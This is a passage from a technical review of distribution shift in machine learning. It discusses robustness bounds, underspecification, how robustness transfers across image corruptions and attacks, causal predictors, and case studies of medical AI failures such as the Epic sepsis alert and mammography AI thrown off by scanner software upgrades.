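More specific assumptions are more useful. Suppose a model predicts some measurement from a patient's age, and the training patients were all under 70. If the true relation could be any continuous curve, Christiansen and colleagues show that the error beyond 70 has no limit. If the curve can't rise or fall by more than K units per year, two curves that agree up to age 70 can differ by at most 2Kδ at age 70 + δ, which limits the extra squared error to 4K²δ². Christiansen and colleagues prove this bound for the simplest kind of shift they consider.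 If K is 1, a prediction can be off by up to 2 units at age 71 and up to 20 at age 80. The guarantee weakens gradually instead of stopping at the edge of the data, but somebody has to justify K for ages with no data.

The best empirical support for the reply that I would weigh here comes from social science.

In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analysed 680 studies from two projects in which researchers repeated the same experiments across a total of 65 sites. They split the difference between any two sites into two parts. One came from the participants' recorded characteristics, such as age and education, which researchers can compare in advance. The other was a concept shift, meaning that people with the same characteristics responded differently.

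Jin and colleagues found that adjusting for the recorded characteristics was not enough to predict the results at a new site. But the remaining shift was usually no larger than the shift in those characteristics when both were measured on a standard scale. Using this limit, they obtained reliable prediction intervals that were much narrower than those from worst-case methods.

Jin and colleagues attribute this to the sites differing in many small, accidental ways, with no consistent direction. *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2024) develops statistical tools for shifts of this kind. Jin and colleagues limit their conclusion to settings where people try to keep conditions the same, and would not expect it to hold if one study recruited students and the next only middle-aged people. New image-processing software looks more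 like the change in recruitment, since it is a single deliberate change that affects every image.

The reply supports a safety claim about a medical device only if someone shows that undeclared shifts are rare or mild enough where the device will be used. This requires a record of what happened after such shifts, including the harmless ones, because a failure rate can't be calculated from failures alone. The record must also cover models that rely on signals similar to those the device's model uses. The new software doubles B's error but doesn't affect A's, so a good record for A would be little evidence about B. Benchmarks with several kinds of shift can supply part of this evidence.

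### Models that tie on the test set and diverge elsewhere

Developers may not even know which signals their model relies on. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Models A and B would be an example if the tag had agreed with the diagnosis in 80% of images, as the lesion does. A is clearly better on the first hospital's test set, but the two would then have tied. Training could have produced either one, depending on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights.

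An epidemic is a simple example. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Growth of 0.2 per day fits β = 1.2 with D = 1 and β = 0.3 with D = 10 equally well, so nobody can tell from the early data which is correct. At most about 1.5% of the population is infected at once in the first case, and about 30% in the second.

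D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same problem in medical models. They trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, changing only the seed for the last stage of training. The models' AUROC varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the 3,712 images of the ordinary test set, and the smaller sample was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the models had nearly identical calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) on all four familiar types of camera, but their calibration differed markedly on the new one.

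A second test used records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Fifteen models predicted acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead and scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure of precision and recall on the ordinary test set. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the scores dropped and spread further apart. Two models that differed only in their random seed also changed their decisions at mostly different times, so they would have made errors on different patients.

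In genetics, the team built 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye, each using a different selection from groups of closely related genetic variants. All did about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. Their ranking on British participants correlated only weakly (0.135) with their ranking on non-British participants, so choosing the model with the best British score would have done little to find one that transfers.

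The evidence on skin disease is weaker. Ten models varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall, but the difference was statistically significant for only one of the four types tested (p = 0.03). Four tests would produce at least one result that strong by chance about 11% of the time, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

Later work shows that the seed can matter even without a shift. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated comparisons between medical imaging models whose scores vary by one percentage point from seed to seed. The difference between two such models' scores varies by about 1.4 points, no matter how many patients are in the test set. By their formula, a model that scores one point higher has roughly a 24% chance of being no better. They took the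 one-point figure from studies with a few hundred patients, and expect the variation to be smaller in large datasets.

The size of the problem also depends on the model. *MVC-Bench* (2026) trained medical image-and-text models with three seeds each and found that the effect on calibration depended strongly on the underlying network. For language models, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) found that results on unfamiliar test sets swung unpredictably during the training of OPT 30B, but not of the newer OLMo2 32B.

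### Average error of models A and B

The new software makes B twice as bad as its guarantee, but this doesn't settle which model a hospital group should use. That depends on how often each kind of shift occurs. Suppose the new software affects 5% of cases, and the tag is uninformative in a share q of cases. The averages are then

- model A: (1 − q) × 5% + q × 50% = 5% + 45q percentage points
- model B: 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 40% = 21%

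If one case in ten comes from a hospital with an uninformative tag, A errs in 9.5% of cases and B in 21%. If half do, A errs in 27.5% and B still in 21%. B is better on average only when more than about 36% of cases come from such hospitals.

The undeclared shift contributes little to this result. Without the new software, B's average error would be 20% and the threshold would be 33%. Most of B's disadvantage comes from its 20% error in ordinary conditions, which the developers knew about when they chose B. The software would have to affect half of all cases to raise the threshold to 56%.

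Developers who have thought of this shift can estimate q by asking hospitals how they assign patients to scanners, but they have no such way to estimate the frequency of a change that hasn't occurred to them. The average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed across hospitals. At q = 10%, A is much better overall, but a regulator could reasonably reject it because patients at the hospitals with an uninformative tag get a diagnosis no better than a coin toss.

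### The cost of a larger declared set

The developers could respond by adding the new software to U. Suppose the enlarged set lets the tag change freely and lets the lesion's agreement fall as low as 60%. B still has the lowest worst-case risk, so the developers would choose the same model, but the guarantee is weaker because that risk is now 40%.

If they let the lesion's agreement change freely too, neither signal is safe to use, and the best they can guarantee is 50% error, the same as a coin toss. Each time they extend the declared set, the error at the first hospital rises, from 5% with model A to 20% with model B and 50% with the coin. Subbaswamy and Saria's intensive-care models also lost accuracy at the training hospital as the list of declared shifts grew, though they lost less.

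The problem remains when a model can hedge its answers, for example by listing several possible diagnoses instead of one. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a two-worlds argument to show that, without labels from the new setting, a list that must cover the right answer in both worlds becomes less informative. Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs has a similar problem. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves that being cautious about every possibility can force a high error on ordinary inputs.

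Declaring a larger set of shifts doesn't always make a model less accurate on ordinary data. D'Amour and colleagues argue that when a procedure is underspecified, an extra requirement only selects among models that perform equally well on that data. In a preliminary test, they trained a kidney model without the time of day, and it did as well as the original on the ordinary test set. Accuracy falls when the discarded signal carries information that nothing else in the training data supplies, as the scanner tag does. Developers can check for this loss by training the restricted model and comparing it with the original on held-out data, but only for changes they have thought of, which did not include the new software.

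### Whether a certificate makes users less watchful

A guarantee may also lead radiologists to check the model's answers less carefully. This would be riskiest under an undeclared shift, when B's error is 40% but the certificate gives 20%.

B's advantage could disappear if radiologists check its output a little less carefully. Suppose half of all cases have an uninformative tag, so that A errs in 27.5% of cases and B in 21%. If radiologists catch half of A's mistakes, 13.75% of patients get a wrong diagnosis. To match this with B, they have to catch about 35% of its mistakes. If the certificate lowers their catch rate from 50% to 30%, more patients get a wrong diagnosis with B than with A.

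The robustness studies described so far tested models without their users, so they did not measure whether certificates have an effect of this size. The worry is plausible because people tend to accept a computer's advice without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias, but this also happens with models that have no certificate. To isolate the certificate's effect, researchers could give two groups of radiologists the same model, tell only one group about the guarantee, and include some images from an undeclared shift. The difference in how many of the model's mistakes the groups catch would be the number missing from the calculation above.

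## Does robustness to named shifts carry over to unnamed ones?

The two-worlds argument does not show how often a model built for one set of shifts fails under another. Researchers have measured this by preparing models for some shifts and testing them on others. In most of their experiments, robustness carried over partly, and it carried over most when the new shifts resembled the old ones.

### Image distortions

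The clearest experiments are several years old and used smaller networks than today's. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks to sort photographs with various distortions into 16 categories, such as dog, car and chair. A network trained on one distortion far outperformed human observers on it. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance on uniform noise, which changes each pixel's brightness by a random amount. The reverse was also true, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to a person.

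Training on more distortions didn't solve this. The researchers trained two more networks on all but one of the distortions, leaving out uniform noise for one network and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Both were accurate on the eight distortions they had trained on, but scored only 11% to 14% on the missing one. Guessing gives about 6%, and a network trained on the missing noise scored over 70%, so the noisy images still contained enough information to classify them. Human observers beat ordinary networks on nearly all the distortions, including many that people never meet in daily life, so broad robustness is possible in principle.

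Later methods seemed to do much better. The standard test ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Developers improved their scores by adding altered copies of the training images, a technique called data augmentation. To keep the test fair, they did not train on any of the 15 corruptions.

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argued that this precaution was too weak, because an alteration can resemble a corruption without being identical to it. For example, overlaying shifted copies of a photograph produces something like motion blur. They trained models on all 512 combinations of nine simple alterations and measured how close each combination was to each corruption. Models generally had lower error on a corruption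 when their training alterations were closer to it, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

They then wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to ImageNet-C's. They fixed the selection procedure before seeing how the augmentation methods performed, and adjusted the severity so that an ordinary model did about equally badly on both sets. The error rates were as follows.

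| Training method | Original corruptions | New corruptions | Gain over ordinary training, original | Gain, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian looked equally good on the original test. AugMix, which mixes many simple alterations, kept more than half of its gain on the new corruptions, while Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, lost nearly all of it. The remaining gains also depended on which corruptions were used. Without two of the ten new corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had error rates of 57.3% and 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training.

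The new corruptions were not simply harder than the original ones. Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that don't rely mainly on augmentation, including one pretrained on about a billion images. These models' error rates on the new corruptions ranged from 3.4 percentage points lower to 1.1 points higher.

### Attacks on images

An adversarial attack deliberately alters an image to make a model misclassify it. The usual defence is to train on attacked images, most often from an attack called L∞, which limits how much each pixel can change. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 models against eight attacks. They then scored defences on six attacks, including warping and simulated fog and snow, but not on the two common ones, L∞ and L2. A score of 100 means a model does as well against an attack as models trained specifically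 for that attack.

An ordinary model scored 14.0 on average over the six attacks other than L∞. Moderate L∞ training raised this average to 42.3, so much of the protection transferred. Stronger L∞ training raised the score against L∞ from 72.1 to 89.1, but lowered the average over the other six to 37.5. A developer who tested only L∞, the declared attack, would have picked the model with less protection against the others.

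Training against L2 attacks, which limit the total change to the image, worked better than training against any other single attack. It raised the six-attack average to 50.7 and helped even against snow, which is very different from L2, though not against fog. It also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 86.7% to 76.8%. Training against L2 and L∞ together took twice the computation and raised the average to only 50.9.

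### From artificial changes to new photographs

Corruptions and attacks are changes that a program makes to existing images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues examined whether robustness to these changes helps with unmodified photographs from a different source. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that some of the same researchers had helped collect to reproduce ImageNet's test set.

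Among models with no special robustness training, accuracy on the original test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (r² = 1.00 after rounding). It predicted accuracy on ObjectNet, which contains objects in a variety of scenes, nearly as well (r² = 0.95). This is strong evidence for one kind of transfer, because developers who made a model more accurate on the original test set usually made it more accurate on the two new datasets too, without declaring any shifts.

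The correlation also means that a high score under a shift may come from general accuracy instead of robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore defined the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ and acc₂ are its accuracies on the original and shifted test sets, and β(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same original accuracy achieve. If ordinary models with 80% accuracy typically fall to 70%, a model that falls from 80% to 75% has an effective robustness of five points.

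By this measure, robustness to corruptions was only weakly correlated with robustness on ImageNetV2 (r = 0.24), and robustness to attacks was not correlated with it (r = −0.05). Training on much larger and more varied datasets helped most, but the gains were small. In the best case, the fall in accuracy on ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6 points to 7.5. More data alone did not guarantee a gain, since one network trained on 300 times the usual amount had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

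Results are better on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. Some models trained on extra data were up to 29.1 points more accurate there than their ordinary accuracy predicted. Combining two augmentation methods gained 11.2 points, so training on artificial alterations can help with real images. Mintun and colleagues propose that this training helps when the alterations look like the real changes, which would explain why it helped on ImageNet-R but hardly at all on ImageNetV2.

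The correlation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data has exceptions. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one network had misclassified. Models less accurate than that network scored near chance on them, while for more accurate models each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. In the genetics experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, a model's ranking on British participants did little to predict its ranking on others. The correlation can reverse when a model gets its extra accuracy from something like a scanner tag, as model A does.

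Broad pretraining has since become standard, but named changes can still cause large drops in accuracy. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports language-model accuracy on five tasks under two changes each, such as added typos or a switch to another language. Accuracy fell in all ten cases, by 1 to 27 points. The largest fall, from 98% to 71%, came from rewording the sentences in a task where the model has to supply the right name. The experiment included no model without pretraining, so it doesn't measure how much pretraining helped.

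The researchers also tried to predict which of the model's answers would be correct after each change. In eight of the ten cases, their best method used the internal variables that cause the model's answer. This supports the idea that causal relations are more stable under such changes than other correlations. The result concerns predicting a model's errors, but other researchers have tested whether causal information makes the models themselves more accurate.

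### Causal predictors on tabular data

A simple way to build a causal predictor is to use only inputs that cause the outcome, assuming their effect is the same everywhere. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* on 16 tasks in areas such as health, employment and politics. Each dataset came from several populations or settings, and they trained models on some and tested them on others.

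They sorted the inputs using published research and, for some tasks, medical advice. In the diabetes task, for example, they counted four of the 25 inputs as causal, including education and past smoking. A broader "arguably causal" group had 17 inputs, including some, such as obesity, that can be both a cause and a result of diabetes. They excluded high blood pressure from both groups because diabetes can cause it.

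In all 16 tasks, models that used every input had the highest accuracy in both the familiar and the new settings, within the margin of error. The causal models generally did not lose less accuracy when moved to new settings. In seven tasks they did little more than predict the more common answer. Adding effects of the outcome to the causal inputs improved accuracy in new settings in all five tasks where the researchers could identify such effects. In the eight tasks with enough data to try them, special training methods, including invariant risk minimization, never improved on ordinary models that used the arguably causal inputs.

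Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that these tasks don't meet the conditions under which causal predictors should do better. They looked at three tasks with the largest gaps between the two types of model. Many of the supposedly causal inputs, such as race and place of birth in the income task, were among those whose relation to the answer had changed most. For many non-causal inputs, that relation had hardly changed. Some inputs may have been misclassified, or unrecorded factors may have affected both the inputs and the answer.

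Machlanski and colleagues then simulated data in which they could control the shift. The model with all inputs was more accurate when the non-causal inputs kept their relation to the answer, but the causal model was more accurate when that relation reversed. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) describes a similar simulation about lung cancer. A model that used smoking, diet and lung volume did slightly better than one without lung volume on patients like those in the training data, but worse in a simulated randomized trial.

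These simulations support the theory, but developers who want to use causal inputs still have to identify them with the same incomplete knowledge that Nastl and Hardt had. The shift also has to be large enough, since in Nastl and Hardt's own simulations causal inputs did better only under a strong shift.

Their result is weaker evidence against graph-based methods, which don't discard every effect of the outcome. The lung cancer tool, for example, keeps chest pain. Nastl and Hardt name two medical tasks where such methods may do better, including predicting hospital deaths after a change of record system.

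### Hospital records over time

In most of these experiments, researchers selected the shifts. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) instead tested shifts that arose over time in a Boston hospital's intensive-care records. Networks predicted four outcomes, including death and sepsis, from data available four hours after admission. Those trained on patients from 2008–2010 did worse on patients from 2017–2019, with the largest drop for sepsis, where AUROC fell by 0.09. Among 100 typical patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, this would mean missing about one more case.

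The researchers then trained models on data from 2008 to 2016, using methods designed to find relations common to all periods or to perform well in the worst one. On the 2017–2019 patients, some of these models did slightly better than ordinary models trained on the same years, and others did slightly worse. Tuning had mostly resulted in settings at which the methods barely affected training, and stronger settings brought no gain. Giving some of the methods up to 1,500 unlabelled records from the new period did not help either.

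Newer labelled data did help. Extending ordinary training from 2008–2010 to 2008–2016 raised AUROC on the latest patients by up to 0.049, and models trained on 2017–2019 data were better still, by up to 0.071. The special methods evidently gained little on later patients from whatever stayed constant between 2008 and 2016, at least in this hospital and with this type of network.

Other clinical work is more encouraging. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (2023) studied networks pretrained on large numbers of unlabelled patient records. *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that such models have proved more robust to change over time. It also reports that domain generalization, the family of methods that Guo and colleagues tested, has been used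 successfully to predict readmissions of diabetic patients across hospitals. So the Boston result does not show that these methods fail in medicine generally.

### Medical shifts that change several things at once

Many robustness methods assume that only one part of the data-generating process changes. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, checked this assumption in two applications. One was a model that identifies skin conditions, trained on 12,024 cases from two US states. The gap in its accuracy between the best- and worst-served age groups was 1.05 percentage points on the US test set and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

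To find out why, the researchers drew a simple causal graph and tested each part of it for changes. The Colombian patients were older. Three of the 27 diagnostic categories also differed in frequency after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, and the images still differed after they adjusted for diagnosis too. They call this a compound shift, and correcting for prevalence alone would not be enough to address it.

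The second model predicted which intensive-care patients would stay more than three days. The researchers trained it on patients in general units and tested it on patients in cardiac units. Age, sex, other illnesses and treatments all differed between the two groups. A patient's reason for admission affects nearly everything else in the record, and the model did not have that information. One existing method guarantees fairness under a shift by selecting only inputs that satisfy certain independence conditions. For this graph, it would have selected no inputs.

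Schrouff and colleagues then adjusted the model's predictions to equalize its error rates across age groups in the general units. This reduced the largest difference in accuracy between age groups from 7% to 0.8% in those units, but increased it from about 7% to 11.4% in the cardiac units, whose patients were unfamiliar to the model.

Their tests are better at detecting a change than at ruling one out. With few patients, a real difference may not reach statistical significance, and the tests can't examine unrecorded variables. Real medical shifts may therefore be even more mixed than these results indicate.

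### Which experiments can answer the question

No benchmark can contain a truly unforeseen shift, because somebody has to think of a shift before putting it in the benchmark. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) calls an adversary unforeseen if it can make every alteration the defender assumed, plus others. But a tester has to specify those other alterations to measure robustness to them, so these attacks are undeclared but not unforeseen in the sense used here. The same is true of Mintun and colleagues' new corruptions, because people wrote the 30 candidates from which an algorithm picked the final ten.

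Experiments with held-out shifts are still useful, provided those shifts are unlike the ones in training. Mintun and colleagues recommend dividing corruption types the way developers usually divide images, with some for training, others for tuning and a dissimilar set for the final test. Training a specialist model on the held-out shift, as Geirhos and colleagues did, helps show whether good performance was possible at all. Results should also be compared with those of an ordinary model trained on the same data, because a gain in general accuracy can otherwise look like robustness.

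A test of this kind usually includes few types of shift, however many images it has. Suppose a model passes on all ten held-out types. Even if those ten were a random sample of the types it will meet in use, the model could still fail on up to 26% of the types it meets, because a model with that failure rate would pass all ten about 5% of the time. The ten are also not a random sample, since people can only list shifts they think of.

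Medical studies may also have too few patients. *A multimodal deep learning model for predicting impending rupture* (2026) concludes that its model for detecting when a bulging abdominal artery is about to burst is robust across the main makers of CT scanner. The comparison used 33 patients across four makers. The model had a perfect AUROC on Philips scanners, but only two of those nine patients were positive cases. For General Electric, with 16 patients, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.53 to 1.00. Results this uncertain can't distinguish a robust model from one that fails on one maker's scanners.

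Testing on later patients comes closest to testing for unforeseen shifts. Guo and colleagues chose the dates but not how the hospital's patients, treatments and record-keeping would change, and they tuned their models without labels from the final period. However, their study covers only one hospital and one sequence of changes. A stronger design would freeze many models before use and track them at many hospitals for several years, recording harmless changes as well as failures.

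## Medical AI failures, case by case

Case histories show which changes reached hospitals, who noticed them and what happened to patients. The systems below range from a sepsis alert used in hundreds of hospitals to research models that no clinic used. Only one of them, the eye-screening system IDx-DR, is known to have had FDA authorization for the use described.

### The sepsis alert at the University of Michigan

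Epic Systems sells hospital record software with a built-in sepsis model that scores each patient from 0 to 100. The score is meant as the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. The University of Michigan's hospital sent an alert when the score reached 6, according to the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the model. The published accounts of the case mention no test under epidemic conditions, and the model had no FDA authorization.

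In April 2020, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses reported too many alerts and the hospital switched them off. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, blame dataset shift, writing that the pandemic changed the hospital's patients and with them the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. For a model that relies on fever, this is a concept shift. Suppose 30 of 100 feverish patients have bacterial sepsis. If 100 feverish COVID patients without it then arrive, the share falls from 30% to 15%, although bacterial sepsis looks the same as before.

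Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted sepsis model alerts at Michigan and in three other health systems. They aligned the hospitals by the date of their first COVID case.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
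| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the rise in the last column is unrelated to the model's accuracy, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the relatively healthy patients were gone. If none of those patients would have triggered an alert and nothing else had changed, the same 953 daily alerts would have reached 14% of the remaining patients. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients, false alarms or both.

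The counts can't separate these explanations, because Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They note that more than a quarter of hospitalized COVID patients in the first wave died or needed intensive care. Many of the extra alerts may therefore have identified people who were seriously ill, though not with the bacterial sepsis that hospital procedures were designed for. The concept shift is plausible, but nobody has shown how much of the increase it caused. The documented problem was the burden on staff, and neither publication reports whether the extra alerts, or their absence afterwards, harmed any patient.

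The pandemic was an undeclared but foreseeable shift. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* cites Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases and completely missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic. A paper in *Science* described its failures in 2014, four years before Epic released its model. A tester could not have predicted the specific virus, but could have added feverish patients without bacterial infections to old hospital records and counted the model's alerts.

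A declared-shift method would probably not have kept the alert useful. The developers could have marked the mechanism behind fever as changeable and deleted it, but a viral illness also affects heart rate, breathing and blood tests. A model protected against changes in all of these would have little information left for making predictions, like the intensive-care model that was protected against 12 possible shifts and did worst at every hospital. Finlayson and colleagues, who include Subbaswamy and Saria, the developers of several methods described earlier, recommend such methods for differences between sites and for changes in clinical practice. For new diseases, they suggest temporarily switching the model off or retraining it. Even a perfectly accurate model might have sent more alerts than the staff could handle that April.

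### Poor performance before the pandemic

The Michigan alert was already performing poorly before COVID. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the model missed 1,709 of those cases (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63.

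The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came largely from differences in how sepsis was defined and timed. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. A model can score well on that test by recognizing patients whom doctors are already treating. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and dropped scores recorded after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was not the clinically meaningful one. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study.

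Calling this a distribution shift is a stretch, because the two teams would have disagreed about the same patients. The case resembles that of the two hospitals that grade scans on different scales. The weakness of billing codes was foreseeable, and Singh called it well recognized. A worst-case guarantee would not have exposed it, because the calculation takes the labels as given. If the labels record when doctors noticed sepsis, the guarantee covers how well the model predicts doctors' behaviour.

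A graph-based method could have helped with one of the original model's predictors, antibiotic orders. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists their use among the possible reasons for the model's poor results elsewhere. An antibiotic order often means that a doctor already suspects an infection. Like the aspirin in the lung cancer example, these orders depend on local prescribing habits, which developers can declare as changeable.

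Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the new version is trained locally and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, where its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The original model scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the original, compared with 95 using the new version.

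The new version's scores are not comparable across hospitals. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. At those thresholds, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. The model is also unreliable in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, and the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, so the model caught closer to 42% of all cases there in advance.

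Local training is reactive, so tuning on last year's patients does not protect a hospital from the next new disease. All four health systems had tuned the model on their own records, so the study cannot show how it would perform without tuning. Wong, Currey and colleagues do not give the second version's FDA status.

Singh co-wrote the letter and all three of the Michigan team's evaluations, so they are not independent of one another. However, other health systems also found the original model inaccurate.

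### A software upgrade in Scottish breast screening

The invented X-ray example included new image-processing software that nobody had listed. Something similar happened to Mia, an AI system from Kheiron Medical Technologies that reads mammograms and recommends which women to recall for further tests. Mia had a European CE mark, and Kheiron had trained and tested it on images from four manufacturers' machines, including Hologic's. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023) covered 275,900 mammograms. But nobody had evaluated Mia on the Hologic model used by the screening service in Grampian, north-east Scotland.

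Researchers there ran Mia on 55,916 past screens. At the maker's preset threshold, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the service had recalled 5.0%. The maker then used some of the local data to set a new threshold, which revealed a second problem. Recalls jumped suddenly on a different date for each machine, and the dates matched upgrades to the machines' software. Mia recalled 8% to 13% of women in the months before an upgrade and 24% to 39% afterwards. The first human reader's monthly rate never rose above 8%.

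With separate thresholds for the old and new software, Mia's recall rate fell to 13.0%. It also found 277 of the 303 cancers in the final test data, down from 298 but still more than the first human reader's 261. The study used old images, so the errors affected no patients. If Mia had been in use, the radiologists might not have suspected the upgrade. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes the upgrade's effect on the images as hardly visible to the human eye.

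The new machine model and the upgrade are both undeclared but foreseeable shifts, real examples of the scanner that falls outside an old declaration. Mackenzie and colleagues cite studies from 2009 and 2014 in which image processing affected how well human readers found cancers, and a tester could have processed the same images in several ways.

A robustness guarantee would have been useful only if it covered the right measure. Mia had a high AUROC of 0.95 across all the screens, even though it was about to recall almost half of them. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients. If new software raises every patient's score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but more women cross a fixed threshold. To cover this failure, the declared set of shifts would have to include different kinds of image processing, and the loss would have to count unnecessary recalls.

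Even then, the developers would have had a long list to cover. Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 mammography machines across the UK. Each of the seven models had between two and seven software versions in use at about the same time, and some centres had their own processing settings. Manufacturers' notes on what an upgrade changes are not always complete, and hospitals can't always reverse one. (Mackenzie and colleagues identify the troublesome Hologic software as version 1.10, whereas the Scottish researchers reported 1.8, so a hospital would have trouble even looking up whether its own machines were affected.)

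Mackenzie and colleagues see a strong case for training AI on the unprocessed images, which change less from one version to the next. This would prevent much of the shift, but hospitals rarely keep those images, and the AI would still be exposed to changes in the X-ray dose or the detector.

### The same kind of machine in London

A similar problem appeared in London in late 2023 with a different system, Google's mammography AI. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first tested it on the records of 115,973 women, most of them screened in 2016, and it found more cancers than the first human reader. They then ran it at 12 screening sites, where it processed 9,266 new cases without influencing anyone's care. This was a UK research deployment, outside the FDA's remit.

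The researchers had set the thresholds using the older data. After about two weeks, the AI was recalling 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. They had aimed for a gap of no more than two percentage points, so they adjusted the thresholds. The AI's rate then fell to 6.7% at the first service, two points above the human rate for that period. At the second it fell only to 10%, more than five points above the human rate.

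One likely cause was the mammography machine used in Grampian, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions. The older London-area and other UK records contained relatively few images from this machine, and the AI recalled 10.9% of the women in those images, compared with 6.3% for an older Hologic machine. But human readers had also become less likely to recall healthy women since 2016, and the mix of patients had changed. The study did not measure how much each factor contributed.

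This case comes closest to a declared shift. Kelly and colleagues expected equipment and image processing to change. They had a procedure for reviewing the thresholds and did not promise that the first ones would be right. The specific change was also foreseeable, since the Scottish results had appeared earlier in 2023.

Kelly and colleagues found that the AI ranked cases as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both the old and the new data when they scored each breast separately. A method that protected the ranking would therefore have improved little. The sites needed a threshold suited to their current machines, and two weeks of local recall rates were enough to show that the original was wrong. But recall rates are of little use for detecting missed cancers, and the whole deployment included only 73 cancers found by screening, too few to check reliably whether the new thresholds missed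 more.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

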